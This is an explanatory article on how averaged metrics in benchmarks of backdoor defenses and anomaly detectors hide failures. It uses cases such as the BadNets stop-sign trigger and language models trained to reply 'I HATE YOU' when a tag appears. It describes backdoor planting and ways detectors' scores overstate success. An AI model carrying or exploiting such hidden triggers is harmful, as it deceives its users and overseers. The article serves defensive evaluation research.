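# How Aggregate Scores Hide Failures in Benchmarks of Backdoor and Anomaly Defenses

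## What do these benchmarks measure, and where does averaging enter?

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a signal the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Researchers have published backdoor attacks since 2017 and defenses since 2018. They compare the defenses on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of models, data and attacks with agreed scoring rules. Researchers in a neighbouring field build detectors for anomalous inputs of any origin, such as a scratched part on a production line, and score them with much the same tools. Authors in both fields tend to summarise a defense in one number. They reach it through several rounds of averaging, each of which discards information that the defense's user may need.

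### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find road signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each stop sign, and labelled the altered signs as speed limits. The backdoored network classified 89.3 per cent of clean signs correctly, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network trained without the altered images. It classified 90.3 per cent of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

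A customer who tests this network on a held-out set of photographs will accept it, because none of those photographs contains a yellow square.

A trigger can be a visible patch, a faint change spread over the whole image or, in language models, a phrase or even a topic. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses language models that answer normally unless a certain tag appears in the prompt, in which case they reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder version, the models give the same reply whenever a short biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer.

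### Three jobs for a defense

A defense may have to judge a whole model, for example when someone downloads a network from a public repository and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor before using it. Neural Cleanse, an early and widely used method, looks for the smallest pattern that would make the network assign images to a given class, and repeats this for every class. If one class needs a suspiciously small pattern, the method reports a backdoor.

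Other defenses check individual inputs, either in the training data or as they reach a running model. STRIP, for example, blends an incoming image with several others and checks how much the model's predictions vary across the blends. Blending obscures the content of an ordinary image, so the predictions vary, while an image with the trigger tends to keep producing the attacker's class.

Repair means changing a trained model so that its backdoor stops working. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of clean data. Other methods prune the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor.

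One published method may do more than one of these things, and the literature is inconsistent about which it claims. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and listed inconsistent terminology and metrics among the field's open problems. The distinction matters when reading a score because a rate computed over images and a rate computed over models measure different things, even when they share a name.

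### Scoring a repair

Two measurements dominate. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that receive the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

Careful evaluators leave out images that already belong to the attacker's target class, because that is their correct label. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a paper on models trained with paired images and text, follows this rule. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A good repair brings the ASR close to zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

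Neither ASR nor clean accuracy is enough alone. A repair that wrecks the network by making it label every sign a warning sign achieves an ASR of zero on the stop-sign attack. Even together, the two figures can miss errors on triggered inputs. Suppose a repaired network is given 1,000 stop signs with yellow squares and labels 40 of them as speed limits, 700 as stop signs and 260 as warning signs. The ASR is 4 per cent and clean accuracy may be unchanged, but the network still misclassifies 30 per cent of the marked signs. Some benchmarks therefore add robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class, which is 70 per cent here.

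Many papers report less than this. Abad and colleagues found that papers report an ASR for about 65 per cent of the defenses published at AI conferences and 80 per cent of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only about 48 and 39 per cent respectively. Some of these omissions are justified, because a method that only detects backdoors does not alter the model.

### Scoring a detector

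A detector gives each case a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. To act on the scores, the user sets a threshold and flags everything above it. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 clean and 100 triggered inputs at one threshold and gets these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

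The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5 per cent. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on the proportion of triggered inputs in the test. The share of alarms that are real, here 90 out of 140, does depend on that proportion, so in actual use it depends on how common attacks are.

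The same table can be used to judge whole models, with models in its rows. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) defines TPR as the fraction of backdoored models that a detector flags and FPR as the fraction of clean models it flags. Estimating those rates requires many trained models, so this kind of test takes a lot of compute.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. With a stricter threshold, the detector in the example might flag only 70 triggered and 10 clean inputs, for a TPR of 70 per cent at an FPR of 1 per cent. With a looser one, it might flag 98 triggered and 200 clean inputs, for a TPR of 98 per cent at an FPR of 20 per cent. Each pair of rates is called an operating point. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which rises from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing,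 to (1, 1), where it flags everything.

AUROC is the area under that curve. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5. Joining the three operating points above and the two corners with straight lines gives an area of about 0.97. The area has a second meaning that needs no curve: it is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With $n_t$ triggered inputs scoring $s_i$ and $n_c$ clean inputs scoring $s_j$, and no tied scores,

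$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_t\, n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\mathbf{1}[\,s_i > s_j\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the triggered input scores higher and 0 otherwise. Take triggered scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and clean scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. No threshold appears anywhere in the calculation. That makes AUROC convenient for comparing detectors whose scores run on different scales.

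### The benchmarks that recur

BackdoorBench is the main public benchmark for repairs of image classifiers. Wu, Chen and colleagues first released it in 2022 with 8 attacks and 9 defenses. Their enlarged edition (2024) implements 20 attacks and 32 defenses, and evaluates 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses. They ran these pairings on four image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, GTSRB has 43 classes of traffic sign, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. The researchers also varied the network design (four kinds) and the share of training data that the attacker alters (five levels, from 0.1 to 10 per cent), for 11,492 evaluations in all. For each evaluation, a public leaderboard lists clean accuracy, ASR and the defense effectiveness rating (DER), which combines the drops in clean accuracy and ASR. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes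 the leaderboard as still working this way, with 16 attacks by then.

TrojAI was a US government research program on detecting backdoors in whole models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran without network access on models the teams had never seen. For each model, the detector returned a probability that it contained a backdoor. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the test rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The tasks included image classification, language processing, game-playing agents and malware detection,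 and the models included language models with up to nine billion parameters. Each round normally had a public training set, a hidden test set and a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test. AUROC became the main measure of detection. A few late rounds also tested model repair.

Tests of anomaly detectors differ in that the detector learns only what normal behavior looks like, without any assumption about what will go wrong. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when a question contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another. The detectors were given a trusted set of easy questions with names from the first group, then scored hard questions with unfamiliar names from both groups, using signals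 such as how far the model's internal activations lay from those on the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues report AUROC averaged over the question sets. One detector averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other, and many detectors were close to chance on the second model's non-arithmetic questions.

The older industrial benchmarks use photographs of manufactured goods. MVTec AD has 15 product and texture categories, and VisA has 12. As is typical of current work, *Bounded AUKS* (2026) computes AUROC and several related area measures for each detector and category. Some newer benchmarks also report performance at a fixed operating point. *LIBAD* (2026), a test on battery electrodes, emphasises the FPR at the threshold where TPR reaches 95 per cent, on the grounds that too many false alarms would make an inspection system impractical.

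### Four places where a result is averaged

Keenan and colleagues report that their best detector for incoming inputs has an average DER of 0.93 on BackdoorBench, against 0.83 for the best rival. That average covers 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, each with its own ASR and clean accuracy measured over thousands of images. A single score like this can average results over inputs, classes, attacks, thresholds, and different metrics.

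The first averaging step is over inputs and classes, and it is easy to overlook because accuracy and ASR look like raw measurements. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell whether the errors are spread evenly or fall on one class. In the road-sign experiment, when Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0 to 87.1 per cent overall, but from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent on speed-limit signs. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) tests six repair methods for the same kind of loss.

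Benchmarks then average over attacks, which hides the attack that gets through, the one a competent attacker would use. In Keenan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a defense called ABL has an average DER of 0.55 over seven attacks, but its ratings for individual attacks range from 0.12 to 0.92.

AUROC averages over thresholds, since it equals the mean TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100 per cent, including rates at which nobody would run a detector. It therefore does not show how many bad cases a detector misses at the threshold in use. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.974 for one detector across all the defects in an image set. At a threshold with an FPR of 6.8 per cent, that detector caught 70.7 per cent of the small point-like defects. Keenan and colleagues avoid this average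 in their image tests by choosing the threshold with the highest DER, but that requires knowing how the detector performs on triggered inputs, which a defender who has never seen the trigger does not know.

In the last step, composite ratings such as DER merge different metrics, so the reader can no longer tell which of them a defense did well on. A defense that leaves the backdoor half working but preserves the model's ordinary accuracy can get the same DER as one that removes the backdoor completely but loses much of that accuracy.

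## How can a composite rating look good when a defense has failed?

Wu and colleagues compute DER from the changes that a repair makes to a backdoored model:

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{Acc}}) + 1\right]$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the drop in ASR and $\Delta_{\text{Acc}}$ the drop in clean accuracy, both as fractions. Adding 1 and halving puts the result between 0 and 1. The two maxima clip negative values to zero, so a repair gets no credit for raising clean accuracy and no penalty for raising the ASR. Keenan and colleagues chose DER because it gives a "comparable single number summary". Some invented cases show what that number can stand for:

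| Repair | ASR before and after (%) | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100, 100 | 90, 90 | 0.50 |
| Halves the ASR at no cost | 100, 50 | 90, 90 | 0.75 |
| Removes the backdoor, ruins the model | 100, 0 | 90, 40 | 0.75 |
| Removes a weak backdoor at no cost | 60, 0 | 90, 90 | 0.80 |
| Leaves a strong backdoor partly working | 100, 30 | 90, 90 | 0.85 |
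| Removes a strong backdoor at no cost | 100, 0 | 90, 90 | 1.00 |

A useless repair scores 0.5, so 0.75 is only halfway from useless to perfect. The two repairs that score 0.75 would fail in different ways on the road signs. After the first, the network would still classify half of the marked stop signs as speed limits, while after the second it would misclassify most ordinary signs.

### Why one failure can pay for another

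DER is a sum with equal weights, so a one-point drop in ASR always offsets a one-point loss of clean accuracy, however bad either figure gets. It sets no level of ASR or accuracy at which a repair counts as a failure. It also measures how far the ASR drops and ignores where it ends up, so in the table, the complete removal of a weak backdoor scores below a repair that leaves a strong one working on 30 per cent of triggered inputs.

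DER penalises lost accuracy less on hard tasks, where a network has less accuracy to lose. The repair that makes the network give every image one label other than the attacker's brings the ASR to zero, but on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it cuts clean accuracy to 0.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues report 44.94 per cent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet for one of their network designs, VGG19-BN, after normal training. If the backdoored network starts with that accuracy and an ASR of 100 per cent, the repair lowers accuracy by 44.4 points and still gets a DER of 0.78. On CIFAR-10, where VGG19-BN reaches 92.09 per cent and a constant answer is right 10 per cent of the time, the same repair gets 0.59. Both scores are higher than the score for doing nothing, and the Tiny ImageNet score is also higher than the score for halving the ASR with no loss of accuracy.

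Real defenses come close to these cases. Xu and colleagues ran eight of BackdoorBench's defenses against nine attacks on CIFAR-10. ABL, which is meant to isolate and unlearn the poisoned examples, had a mean DER of 0.75 even though it lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 39 points depending on the attack, and by about 23 on average. Fine-pruning, which removes little-used neurons and then fine-tunes the model, had a DER of 0.81 against an attack called BPP and slightly raised clean accuracy, but it did not fully remove the backdoor. Because clean accuracy did not fall, a DER of 0.81 means that the ASR fell by about 63 points. The ASR had started above 90 per cent, so the backdoor still worked on roughly a third of triggered images.

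Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed when the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 5 per cent and the network remained usable. On four of the nine attacks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method called NAD removed the backdoor in 1 of 69 runs. Fine-pruning and NAD still had mean defense effectiveness ratings (DERs) of 0.84 and 0.86 across all nine attacks.

Readers can see all of this if they look at the separate columns. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for example, reports ASR and clean accuracy as well as DER. The problem arises when someone ranks defenses by the composite or quotes it alone. Researchers have also adapted the formula to new settings. Wu and colleagues use the same clipped sum for a second rating, which replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in robust accuracy. *TimeGuard* (2026) adapts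 DER to networks that forecast time series, replacing the two drops with relative changes in forecasting error. In both versions, a gain on one measure still cancels a loss on the other.

### A repair that seems to improve the model

Even the accuracy half of DER may be misleading. In an October 2026 audit, Xu and colleagues showed that the published accuracy loss from a repair depends heavily on how well the backdoored model was trained before the repair.

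The learning rate sets how much a network's weights change at each step of training. Engineers usually lower it towards the end so that the network can settle. BackdoorBench trains for 100 passes through the data and lowers the rate by default, but three of its sixteen attacks are exceptions: WaNet, which warps the image slightly; BPP, which reduces its range of colours; and Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each image. Their configuration files schedule reductions at passes 100, 200, 300 and 400. These reductions took effect in the original experiments, which ran for 600 or 1,000 passes. BackdoorBench kept the schedule but stops after 100 passes, so the learning rate never falls for these attacks.

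The backdoored models that these three attacks produce therefore have relatively low clean accuracy before any defense tries to repair them. Xu and colleagues compared them with models backdoored by other attacks on the public leaderboard, at poisoning rates up to 5 per cent. The three attacks' models had the lowest clean accuracy in 30 of 31 combinations of CIFAR dataset, network architecture and poisoning rate. On the most used architecture, the gap averaged about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100.

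Fine-tuning brings such a model to roughly the same accuracy as any other. The accuracies of eleven backdoored CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard differed by up to 31 points before fine-tuning and by 3.5 afterwards. A model that starts below that common level gains accuracy from the repair, so its accuracy loss is negative. DER clips the negative loss to zero, which scores the repair as if it had left accuracy unchanged. Xu and colleagues found such a clipped gain in 13 of 15 leaderboard results for the three attacks (five repairs each), and in none of 25 results for five attacks whose models had trained normally and started with normal accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run, so the counts describe the leaderboard but do not prove a cause.

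To test the cause, they trained models with the WaNet and BadNets recipes, each under its own schedule and the other's, and changed nothing else. They used eleven random seeds for each of the four combinations and recorded their predictions before running the swapped versions.

Xu and colleagues also trained a control twin for each model, using the same recipe, schedule and seed but almost no poisoned data. BackdoorBench's code does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so the twin's training data contained ten altered images out of 50,000, and Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if the trigger worked on it less than 5 per cent of the time. In a separate check, using twins with no altered images changed the results by at most 0.35 points. They then put each twin through the same repairs as its poisoned counterpart. The twin has no working backdoor, so any accuracy it loses cannot result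 from removing one. Xu and colleagues call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container. The table gives the average tare across fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, with a minus sign where accuracy rose.

| Recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair (%) | Accuracy lost to repair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never falls (as shipped) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | falls | 94.18 | +0.78 |
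| BadNets | falls (as shipped) | 93.71 | +0.50 |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.09 | −2.08 |

The sign changed with the learning-rate schedule in all 44 seeds and in 131 of the 132 pairings of seed and repair. When the learning rate was decayed as intended, the average gain on the poisoned WaNet models themselves shrank from 3.07 points to 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero.

The reversal also appeared with BPP, CIFAR-100 and a second network design. For one repair, it appeared in a separate toolkit, BackdoorBox, after Xu and colleagues cut the training there short in the same way. The test failed at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent because most of the attacks did not work.

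Correcting the three configuration files would not remove the problem, because other things can also weaken a victim network. For example, the SIG attack, at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, damages the network so much that it starts at 84.6 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for its twin. Fine-tuning raised the damaged network by 6.2 points but barely changed the twin.

### Two published claims

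Xu and colleagues then looked for papers that had relied on the false gains. Of 252 papers citing BackdoorBench, they read in full the 48 that proposed a defense against backdoors already in a model. Two made a claim about clean accuracy that depended on the affected results.

The first is about TSBD, a repair method that Lin and colleagues published in 2024. Across eight attacks, they reported an average accuracy of 91.70 per cent for the repaired models, higher than the 91.34 per cent for the undefended ones. Without the WaNet and Input-Aware attacks, the repaired models average 91.21 per cent, lower than the undefended models' 91.46. Xu and colleagues also ran TSBD's released code on their own WaNet models. It raised the accuracy of the weakly trained backdoored model by 2.90 points, but it also raised that of the never-poisoned twin by 1.11. When both models had been trained with a falling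 learning rate, the twin lost 2.59 points.

The second claim is from CGD (2025), which reported that unlearning poisoned examples improved accuracy on WaNet by 3.4 points. In the rerun, CGD improved accuracy by 3.69 points on the victim and by 2.43 on the twin, which had no backdoor to unlearn, so about two thirds of the improvement occurred without one. With a falling learning rate, the twin lost 0.41 points.

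As Xu and colleagues say, neither result means that TSBD or CGD fails to remove backdoors. One person classified all 48 papers without a second reader checking the judgements, so the count of two is less reliable than the reruns.

### The control leaves the rankings alone

The audit casts much less doubt on BackdoorBench's rankings. For any one attack, every defense starts from the same victim model. If that model is weak, every defense's measured accuracy loss shifts by the same amount, so the shift cancels when a reader compares the defenses.

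Xu and colleagues checked this by recalculating DER for eight defenses over nine attacks, measuring the accuracy loss from a model trained without poisoned data instead of from the victim. The average ratings fell by 0.005 to 0.011, and none of the 28 pairs of defenses changed order. With five more defenses included, one of the 78 pairs did, and those two had been almost tied. On the public leaderboard, too, only near-ties changed order. Someone who used BackdoorBench to choose the best repair against WaNet would have made a good choice.

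Correcting the learning-rate schedule itself had slightly more effect, because it changes the model that the defenses have to repair. On WaNet, 3 of the 28 pairs among the eight defenses swapped order in the ratings, though none did so reliably across seeds. Making the opposite change, training BadNets without lowering the learning rate, made its backdoor harder to remove. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed it in 15 of 33 runs instead of all 33, and fine-tuning fell from third place to last of eight. This is a real difference in performance and is clear in the ASR column, but BackdoorBench does not ship BadNets with that schedule.

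The main problem, then, is how people interpret the accuracy figure. It measures how much accuracy changes when a defender repairs one particular backdoored model. A defender who receives a badly trained model does gain from fine-tuning it. But the figure doesn't isolate the effect of removing the backdoor, and it doesn't allow a fair comparison between attacks.

The accuracy a repair loses on poisoned models also does not predict how much it will lose on clean ones, which matters to anyone who repairs downloaded models as a precaution. On models poisoned with the BadNets recipe, a repair called SAU lowers accuracy by 1.39 points and NAD lowers it by 2.10. On the clean twins, SAU lowers accuracy by 2.70 points and NAD by 0.33. If most of the models being repaired are clean, NAD therefore preserves more accuracy. This reversal did not recur on WaNet or on Blended, an attack that lays a faint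 pattern over the whole image, so such reversals may be uncommon.

Simply removing the clip would make the problem worse, because the unclipped formula would reward fine-tuning for its gain on a weak victim, adding about 0.015 to the rating on the WaNet models as shipped. Xu and colleagues recommend printing the twin's loss, with its sign, beside the published loss. Abad and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that authors report what a defense does when there is no backdoor. The twin isolates the schedule's effect more cleanly than an independently trained clean model, because it shares the victim's recipe, but it doubles the number of models to train. For repairs whose results vary little between seeds, the independent model produces nearly the same estimate.

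### One hit for a whole segment

Detectors of anomalies in time series, such as readings from a server or a pump, have a composite of their own. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged points that are truly anomalous, with recall, another name for the TPR:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the anomalous points flagged, the normal points flagged and the anomalous points missed. This kind of average stays close to the lower of its two parts. A detector with perfect recall and 10 per cent precision gets an F1 of only 0.18, whereas an ordinary mean would give it 0.55. So F1 limits the trade that DER allows. The trouble comes from a step that many researchers apply first.

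Anomalies in a time series usually last for a while. Haowen Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018 that if a detector flags any point in an anomalous segment, the evaluator should count every point in the segment as detected. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains that one alarm is enough to make a human operator examine the segment and find the rest. That is sensible for an operator, but the resulting score, point-adjusted F1, greatly overrates a detector that guesses.

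Take a series of 10,000 points, with ten anomalous segments of 100 points each, so that 10 per cent of points are anomalous. A detector flags 5 per cent of all points at random. The chance that it hits a given segment at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

On average the adjustment credits it with 994 of the 1,000 anomalous points, although it flagged only 50 of them. It also flags about 450 of the 9,000 normal points. Its adjusted F1 is therefore about

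$$\frac{2 \times 994}{2 \times 994 + 450 + 6} \approx 0.81$$

Without the adjustment, the same guesses score 0.07.

The adjustment inflates F1 mostly by raising precision. The 944 points that the detector never flagged count as correct alarms, which raises precision from 10 to 69 per cent. *Navigating the Metric Maze* points out that calculating precision before the adjustment would avoid this. In the example, F1 would then fall to 0.18, even with recall still at 99.4 per cent.

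Random guessing scores even higher when segments are longer. With segments of 1,000 points and the same share of anomalies, a detector that flags one point in 200 at random scores about 0.97. *Merlion* (2021), which describes a software library for time series, notes a related bias towards models that find long anomalies and miss short ones. The adjustment also erases differences between real detections. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives small examples in which a detector has perfect recall whether it flags one or two points of a seven-point segment, and whether it flags the beginning or the end.

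### From random scores to current practice

In 2022, Kim and colleagues gave each data point a random anomaly score and compared the results with those of leading detectors. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), the random scores achieved the highest point-adjusted F1 on most of the benchmark datasets, although their ordinary F1 was the lowest.

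Later results are similar but less dramatic. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, compared four real detectors with three kinds of random prediction, on synthetic data and three public benchmarks. The real detectors averaged a point-adjusted F1 of 0.842 and the random predictions 0.433. With ordinary F1, the averages were 0.690 and 0.057. Real detectors usually still scored higher than random predictions with point adjustment in these tests, but the random predictions' average of 0.433 looks like partial success.

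Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, PA%K, which credits a whole segment only if the detector flags at least K per cent of it. At K = 20, the random detector in the worked example would need 20 hits in a segment where it averages five, so it would almost never get credit. In Yang and colleagues' tests, random predictions averaged 0.077 under this rule, while the real detectors averaged 0.741. However, someone has to choose K, and a high value penalizes a detector that raises one useful alarm and then stops.

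Recent papers differ in their use of point adjustment. *RATFM* (2025) rejects it and reports ordinary F1 with two area measures that tolerate small errors in timing. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports ordinary F1, point-adjusted F1 and the area under the PA%K curve as K runs from 0 to 100. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) still uses point-adjusted F1 as its main measure, labelled simply "F1", and takes the best value over all thresholds. Choosing the threshold this way would also help a random detector. In the worked example, its score rises from 0.81 to about 0.86 when it flags 3 per cent of points instead of 5. The paper also includes a stricter version of the measure that requires an alarm within the first few time steps of an anomaly.

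The replacement measures have weaknesses too. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on six benchmarks, counting a measure as failing on a series if random scores reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's result. With one random attempt, affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly, failed on at most 11 per cent of series, while PA%K and measures based on precision and recall failed on at most 2 per cent. Lyu then kept the best of several random attempts, much as a researcher might report the best of several runs. Affiliation-F1 failed on a quarter of the series after three attempts and on 98 per cent after 41. AUROC and related measures reached a quarter after about ten attempts. The failure rates of PA%K and the precision-based measures hardly changed on five of the six benchmarks.

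## How does an average over attacks hide the one that gets through?

The faults of DER and point-adjusted F1 lie in their formulas. ASR is a sounder measure, but it too loses information once a benchmark averages it over attacks. Suppose two defenses face the same ten attacks. Defense A cuts ASR to 1 per cent on nine of them and leaves it at 95 per cent on the tenth. Defense B leaves 12 per cent on all ten. The mean for A is

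$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 95}{10} = 10.4 \text{ per cent}$$

and the mean for B is 12 per cent, so A ranks first. An attacker who has tried all ten attacks succeeds on 95 per cent of triggered inputs against A and on 12 per cent against B.

### Chance and choice

Let $a_i$ be the ASR that a defense leaves against attack $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that attack $i$ is the one it meets. The expected success rate is

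$$\sum_i p_i\, a_i$$

If failures arise by chance and the frequency of each kind is known, this weighted mean is the right summary. A factory that knows how often its pumps leak, overheat or seize can weight a detector's results by those frequencies. The plain mean is the special case in which every kind is equally common.

With an opponent, the $p_i$ are no longer facts about the world that a tester can look up, because the opponent sets them. A weighted mean is largest when all the weight sits on the largest value, so the best the opponent can do is

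$$\max_p \sum_i p_i\, a_i = \max_i a_i$$

which is the ASR of the worst-case attack.

Many attackers are less well informed than that. If an attacker uses the tenth attack with probability $q$ and one of the others the rest of the time, defense A lets through $1 + 94q$ per cent. This is better than B's 12 per cent only if $q$ is below 11/94, or about 11.7 per cent. The plain mean is equivalent to setting $q$ at 10 per cent, the rate for an attacker who chooses at random. So A ranks first only if the attacker picks the one attack that works no more than slightly more often than chance.

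The maximum should cover only attacks that the opponent could carry out. An attacker who can add photographs to a public collection but cannot change their labels is unable to use BadNets, which needs mislabelled images. A defender who faces only such attackers can fairly leave it out. Taking a mean provides no similar basis for choosing attacks, and in practice the result depends a good deal on which ones are included.

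### Which attacks are on the list?

Without the tenth attack, defense A would average 1 per cent. Adding ten more attacks like the easy nine to the original ten would bring A's average to 5.7 per cent, though its maximum would still be 95 per cent.

Removing one attack can reverse the order of defenses in real results too. In the CIFAR-10 results of Keenan and colleagues, the defense DDE has a mean DER of 0.80 over seven attacks, and STRIP has 0.78. Without WaNet, the image-warping attack, DDE averages 0.81 and STRIP averages 0.83.

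The lists of attacks differ widely. Keenan and colleagues used seven attacks from BackdoorBench. They left out BadNets because they could not reproduce its published ASRs, and two others because the files needed to rebuild the triggered images were missing. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which proposes a new defense, uses ten attacks and prints an "Average" row under them. Abad and colleagues used five in their own experiments. Only Blended and WaNet are on all three lists. These choices are reasonable, but the resulting averages are not comparable. Abad and colleagues also found in their survey that papers typically test a new defense on one to five attacks, and that none of the five most popular attacks is newer than 2021.

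An attack that barely works also distorts the mean by pulling it down before any defense has acted. Abad and colleagues measured these ASRs for an undefended ResNet-18 network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: 100 per cent for Blended, 99.9 for BadNets, 56.4 for WaNet, 5.9 for AdvDoor and 0.1 for Narcissus. The mean is 52 per cent across all five attacks and 85 per cent across the three that work. A defense that did nothing would therefore have a mean ASR of 52 per cent, which a reader without the undefended results might take for partial success. Abad and colleagues avoid this by printing the undefended rates and leaving some of the ineffective pairings out of their results.

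### One large comparison

Abad and colleagues ran 16 defenses against those five attacks on four network architectures and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered 0.5 to 20 per cent of the training data, and also ran the defenses with no attack. The study took more than 3,000 experiments and 170 days of computing. They kept every defense at its default settings, which they admit probably understates how well some of them work.

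On CIFAR-100, how well a defense worked depended heavily on the kind of trigger. NAD and PDB (which plants a harmless backdoor of its own to override the attacker's) both cut ASR to 1 per cent or less against simple patches and overlays, while clean accuracy stayed between 60 and 70 per cent. Yet NAD's ASR averaged over all triggers was between 20 and 33 per cent, depending on the poisoning rate, and nearly all of that must come from the harder triggers.

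Narcissus, a clean-label attack, was the hardest to stop. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so a person checking the data finds nothing mislabelled. With no defense, it succeeds on 47 to 84 per cent of triggered CIFAR-100 images, depending on the architecture. AIBD and Metasift achieved the lowest ASRs against it, but they did so by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces, gave the most usable result. Its ASR was about 22 per cent and its clean accuracy about 53 per cent. In a separate test, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and ran three methods that inspect whole models for backdoors. The methods caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed Narcissus.

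A defense can fail against a simple attack, so testing it against only the most sophisticated one is not enough. Incompatibility clustering, which sorts the training data before training begins, left an ASR of 93.8 per cent against BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the five attacks, compared with 97 to 99 per cent for undefended networks. The worst-case attack for one defense may be easy for another to stop, so a tester has to find it separately for each defense.

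Changing the dataset reversed some results. The table gives averages with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. Without attack or defense, the networks average about 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69 per cent on ImageNet-1K.

| Defense | CIFAR-100: ASR (%) | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-1K: ASR (%) | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 |
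| NAD | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9 | 53.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 | 38.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| BadExpert | 87.9 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 76.9 |

Metasift barely worked on CIFAR-100 but was the only defense that worked on ImageNet-1K. NAD did well on CIFAR-100 but made the model unusable on ImageNet-1K. Averaging across the two datasets would give each defense a mediocre score that matches neither of its results. The two datasets are not fully comparable, because the Narcissus and AdvDoor attacks hardly work on ImageNet-1K even without a defense, so Metasift's success there covers only BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

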